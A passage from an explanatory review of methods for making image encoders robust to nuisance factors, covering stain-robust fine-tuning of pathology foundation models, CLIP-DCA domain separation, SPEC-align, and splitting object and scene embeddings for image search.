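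A second study, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, reports similar changes for ten encoders, whose average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. For Phikon-v2, the researchers also ran k-means on Camelyon tiles from five hospitals whose data were not used in the fine-tuning. They compared the clusters with the hospital and tissue labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with tissue type rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

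On 63 slide-level tasks from the Patho-Bench benchmark, the average score rose for all ten encoders, and the overall average rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% increase in performance mentioned in the abstract describes the encoders' ranks on three benchmarks, but their scores rose much less.

### How the researchers chose the checkpoint

The SPECTRA researchers used the PathoROB index to choose among checkpoints, the successive versions of an encoder produced during training. They computed the index every 50 steps and used a fixed rule to select a checkpoint, which always fell between steps 100 and 200 of a planned 500. They acknowledge that the rise in the index is therefore not an independent finding.

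The choice probably explains little of the rise. In a side experiment on training batch composition, the step was fixed in advance at 750, and Phikon-v2 still had an index of 0.80 to 0.82 there, compared with 0.47 before training. But the index would be weak evidence about small differences, such as whether SPECTRA works slightly better than the method in the second study.

The preprint for that second study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, had no method section as of September 2026, so readers cannot check how the researchers chose checkpoints. It also did not specify the training objective, the data or how the researchers formed pairs. They have released two of the ten fine-tuned encoders, so others can at least test those.

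SPECTRA's training and checkpoint selection did not use CPTAC, so results on CPTAC are better evidence than the index. The gains there are modest and uneven. Predictions of immune class in lung adenocarcinoma improved for all seven encoders, but predictions of tumour grade in squamous lung cancer got worse for all seven. On HEST, a benchmark for predicting gene activity from tissue, the average correlation between prediction and measurement rose by 0.002 to 0.017.

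Other outside tests were less favourable. Across three ways of classifying tiles from 32 TCGA categories, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. Hospital and cancer type are linked in TCGA, so the original encoders may have benefited from hospital differences that SPECTRA removed. SPECTRA may also have removed useful biological information. Repeating the test with whole hospitals kept out of training could help separate these explanations. Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, also worsened for four of the seven encoders.

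The data only weakly support the idea that better neighbourhoods caused the outside gains. If they did, the encoders whose index rose most should have gained most. Across SPECTRA's seven encoders, the rise in the index and the gain on CPTAC have a rank correlation of about 0.6, which is imprecise with so few encoders. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the index rose by 0.34 for Phikon-v2 and only 0.03 for GenBio-PathFM, but their Patho-Bench averages rose by similar amounts, 1.7 and 1.8 points.

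The gains could also come from additional training on varied tissue. A control like the one for BAP would help. For example, researchers could train on the same tiles but match only altered copies under one stain. The outside tasks mostly measure general usefulness. To test robustness, researchers could take each encoder before and after fine-tuning and repeat the experiment by Grisi and colleagues, in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincide.

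### Keeping the domain but classifying without it

BAP and SPECTRA both try to make the encoder ignore a nuisance factor. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, argue that this can destroy useful knowledge, and that an encoder should recognise domains well so that the classifier can disregard them. Their method, CLIP-DCA, gives CLIP's image encoder two linear outputs. One is trained to match class names and the other to match descriptions of style. To train the second, they generated 4,096 pictures in 512 styles, such as pixel art.

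A further loss term discourages the class and style outputs from sharing information by penalising correlation between entries at the same position in each. This is weaker than the statistical independence that Son and colleagues say it enforces, because the penalty could be zero even if the first entry of the class output equalled the second entry of the style output.

Researchers first trained CLIP to forget DomainNet's styles, so that those styles would approximate domains absent from its training data. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and captioned web pictures, and tested it on 33 other datasets.

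| Training after forgetting | Average accuracy, 33 datasets |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.0% |
| Adversarial training against domain information | 47.5% |
| CLIP-DCA without the separation loss | 49.0% |
| CLIP-DCA | 52.1% |

CLIP-DCA without the separation loss did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so learning about styles didn't help by itself. Adversarial training, which tries to make domains indistinguishable throughout the encoder, did slightly worse. This doesn't contradict SPECTRA's results, because SPECTRA compares the same tissue under different stains and can change the response to stain while holding content nearly constant. Adversarial training has no such pairs, so if one domain contains more dogs than another, an encoder can make the domains harder to distinguish by discarding information about dogs.

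When Son and colleagues started from ordinary CLIP, without the forgetting step, every method that fine-tuned the whole network was less accurate than unmodified CLIP on the datasets least like ImageNet, although CLIP-DCA lost less accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning did. They did not examine nearest neighbours, so it is unknown whether CLIP-DCA's class output places a sketch of a dog closer to photographs of dogs.

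SPEC-align, the training method from Jalali and colleagues, changes neighbourhoods more directly. It brings one encoder's similarities closer to those of a reference encoder. Aligning CLIP with DINOv2 should therefore weaken the groups that CLIP forms by printed text. But the reference encoder determines what counts as an improvement, and background often misleads DINOv2 too. SPEC-align does not correct for background where both encoders rely on it equally strongly.

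### Embedding the object and its surroundings separately

For backgrounds, there is a remedy that requires no retraining. A segmentation program cuts out the object, and the encoder embeds the object and the remaining scene as two pictures. The search then compares objects with objects and scenes with scenes:

similarity = w · (object similarity) + (1 − w) · (scene similarity).

Suppose the query image shows a cow on a beach. A cow in a pasture has an object similarity of 0.9 and a scene similarity of 0.2 to the query, while a dog on a beach has 0.5 and 0.9. With w = 0.5, the pasture cow scores 0.55 and the dog 0.70, so the dog ranks first. With w = 0.8, the scores are 0.76 and 0.58, so the pasture cow ranks first. The user can choose w for each search, and can set it to zero when searching for beaches. BAP fixes the choice during training and loses much of the scene information.

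In tests by Cvejic and colleagues, removing the background corrected many of the encoders' failures, which suggests that the benefit can be large. Retraining part of SigLIP 2 worked even better, but the retraining used the same type of distractors as the tests, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

Using separate embeddings also means segmenting every picture in the collection and embedding it twice, whereas BAP needs cut-out objects only for training, and training with as few as 50 birds came close to its full result. The separation is also imperfect. The surroundings can indicate which object is missing, so the scene embedding's nearest neighbours may still tend to be pictures of the same animal. The system also has to cut out the object before embedding it. Averaging the object's patches from an embedding of the whole photograph takes less computation, but a vision transformer has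 already mixed background information into them.

Neither segmentation nor BAP's compositing can remove a hospital's stain, because it colours the same pixels that show the tissue.
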